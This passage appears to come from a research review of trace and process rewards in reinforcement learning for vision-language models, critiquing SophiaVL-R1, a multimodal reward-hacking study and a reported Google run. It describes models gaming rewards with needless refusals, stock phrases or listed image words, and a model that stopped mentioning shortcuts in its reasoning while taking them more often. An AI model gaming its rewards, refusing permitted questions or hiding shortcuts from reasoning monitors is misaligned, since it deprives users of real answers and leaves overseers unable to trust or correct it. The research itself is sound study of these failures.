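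The Fine Cut result warrants caution for two reasons. A Gemini judge assigned the entire score, and another Gemini model assigned the turn scores, so the two may share preferences. The test also included only 26 Fine Cut tasks, though the team ran each one four times. The decay is also hard to time in practice, because the team chose updates 20 to 30 after seeing the first run go wrong, and someone with a new task would not know in advance when to begin.

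### Trusting the scorer less

In an earlier method, *SophiaVL-R1*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025) lower the weight of the process reward both over time and whenever the scorer seems unreliable. They score the whole trace instead of single steps, partly because they expect a model to exploit step scores by repeating valid steps or adding empty ones. Their scorer is a 3B model trained on about 157,000 traces that a 7B model wrote during GRPO training and a 72B model graded from 0 to 1 for logic, consistency, redundancy and similar qualities.

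For each question, the algorithm compares the average trace score of the rollouts with right answers, $\mu_c$, with that of the rollouts with wrong answers, $\mu_w$. The trust weight is

$$\gamma = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mu_c \ge \mu_w,\\ e^{\mu_c-\mu_w} & \text{if } \mu_c < \mu_w,\end{cases}$$

and the reward at training step $n$ of $T$ is

$$R_i = R_i^{\text{ans}} + \gamma\,\alpha\,e^{-n/T}R_i^{\text{trace}},$$

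where $\alpha$ sets the general influence of the trace score. If wrong answers have better-looking traces by 0.2 on average, the trust weight is 0.82.

| Training of the 7B model | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 69.9% | 45.3% | 58.0% |
| Trace score added, constant weight | 67.4% | 46.3% | 56.7% |
| Trace score with decay over time | 70.2% | 47.8% | 60.0% |
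| Trace score with decay and trust weight | 71.3% | 48.8% | 61.3% |

Simply adding the trace score gave worse results than the answer reward alone on five of seven benchmarks, much as in URSA's experiment. The full method beat the answer reward on all seven. Decay over time accounted for most of the recovery on the three benchmarks in the table, and the trust weight added about one more point on each. Fan and colleagues did not test the trust weight without the decay, so these runs don't show what it would do on its own.

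Both corrections are gentler than they look. Trace scores lie between 0 and 1, so the trust weight cannot fall below $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, even if every wrong answer's trace scores 1 and every right answer's trace scores 0. The decay also ends at about 0.37 rather than zero.

GRPO can undo even this reduction. When every rollout in a group has the right answer, only the trace scores differ. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies those differences however small their weight, so they determine the update unless the weight is exactly zero. The editing study avoids this problem by normalizing the two rewards separately and multiplying by $\lambda$ afterwards. Faithful GRPO also normalizes separately, but it adjusts its weights to meet fixed standards instead of phasing them out.

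Fan and colleagues also report that their model scored 18 points higher on MathVerse than a model that uses VisualPRM, and suggest that their approach provides a better signal than step scores. The comparison cannot support that, because the other system started from a different model, InternVL2.5-8B, and used VisualPRM to choose among its responses, not for training.

### Keyword checks and semantic judges

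If training pushes a model toward a scorer's errors, adding a check on visual evidence helps only if the model cannot easily fool that check. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* with Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. In their main task, the model decides whether to answer or refuse a question about an image. The questions may be harmless, risky or ambiguous.

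A 235B model from the same family compared the responses with a reference, with the image in view. The study reports four measures:

- The **reward hacking rate** is the share of responses that the judge considers hacking, such as a needless refusal or a stock phrase that ignores the question.
- The **newly rewarded failure rate** is the same share among those responses that earn a higher reward than the model's response before reinforcement learning.
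- The **reward-oracle gap** is the average change in quality caused by reinforcement learning, on a scale from 0 to 10.
- The **worse rate** is the share of responses that became worse.

When the newly rewarded failure rate exceeds the ordinary hacking rate, reward gains are concentrated on bad responses. The researchers found this in several settings and conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures. The measure only partly supports that conclusion, because it can include cases where the earlier response was already unacceptable.

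They compared three rewards. The first, which they call "outcome-only", depends on whether the response contains refusal phrases and on a label for the question's risk, with small terms for length and repetition. It never compares the response with a reference answer. On risky questions, a refusal earns +3 and an answer −3; on harmless ones, a refusal earns −1.5 and an answer +1.5; and on ambiguous ones, a refusal earns +2 and an answer +0.5.

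This reward scores the form of the output and favours refusal. A model that is unsure whether a question is risky earns more by refusing whenever the chance of risk exceeds one third. If an answer would be 90 words longer than a refusal, the length penalty lowers that threshold to 23%. In the training set without ambiguous questions, 36% were risky, so a model that always refused would earn more than one that always answered. The study's results for "outcome-only" rewards therefore do not test the ordinary reward for a correct answer.

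The second reward makes refusal less attractive and adds points for words that also appear in a reference response. The third adds points for words from a list of things visible in the image and subtracts them for content words in neither the list nor the reference. Reward hacking rates on the unambiguous questions were as follows.

| Model size | Refusal check | With reference words | With reference and image words |
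|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Checking for image words increased hacking at all four model sizes, although the increase for the 2B model was only about seven responses on 320 test questions. This is probably because a model can mention a knife and a table without using either to answer the question. The rule can also penalize a true description that uses different words from those on the list.

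A semantic judge, which checked during training whether the image supported a response's main claims, had the opposite effect. Adding it to the reward with reference words lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. This fits the results of Just and colleagues, who trained with GPT-4o as a judge of image descriptions.

However, the comparison is less controlled than the study presents it. The keyword check was used in the safety experiment and the semantic judge in an experiment with questions about charts, so the task changed along with the verifier. The same model also served as the judge in training and as the study's standard of quality, which could make the result look better. The study gives fairly good evidence that this keyword check did harm, but only suggestive evidence that a semantic judge would have done better on the same questions.

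Larger models hacked the reward less often, but they still did it. With the refusal check, the 32B model's responses got worse in 54.9% of cases, compared with 26.4% when the reward also counted reference words. Ambiguous questions raised the 2B model's hacking rate with the refusal check from 42.6% to 48.1%.

Yao and colleagues also compared training algorithms under a deliberately bad reward. Whatever the question, it gives +5 for one exact refusal sentence, +1 for a near match and −1 for nearly everything else. The hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others. With DAPO, the rate was 67.2% for the 2B model and 45.5% for the 8B model.

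They recommend GRPO when the reward may be unreliable. But under this reward, learning successfully means learning to hack it, so a slower algorithm will seem more robust. If one of eight rollouts finds the sentence that earns a high reward and the others earn −1, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65, while standard RLOO gives it +6. At the same learning rate, RLOO therefore takes larger steps towards the sentence. It would presumably also take larger steps towards a good answer under a good reward.

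### When the trace stops mentioning the problem

Penalizing what a model writes in its trace can also hide behaviour without removing it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less.

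The same thing could happen with the umbrella chart. In one of the five traces, the model writes that it has not read the March bar and will guess 20. If a judge marks this trace down, the model can avoid the penalty either by reading the bar or by making the same guess and writing that March is 40. The second way may well be easier to learn, and it would remove the only visible sign of the guess.

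Rewards for checkable claims about an image are less exposed to this problem, because the check does not depend on the model being candid. If the model says the March bar is at 40 and it is not, a judge that can read the chart will catch the error, however confident the model sounds. Google's result is therefore a stronger argument against penalizing admissions of doubt than against rewarding true descriptions.

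A reward that only penalizes false claims can still encourage a model to say nothing about what it sees. Xiao and colleagues address this by also requiring specific facts, and Vision-SR1 requires a description that is enough to answer the question. Even then, a model can add a true description to earn the reward and reach its answer another way. Google's run was small and not part of any production model, so it is still unclear how often VLMs would respond to such rewards by hiding their misreadings.
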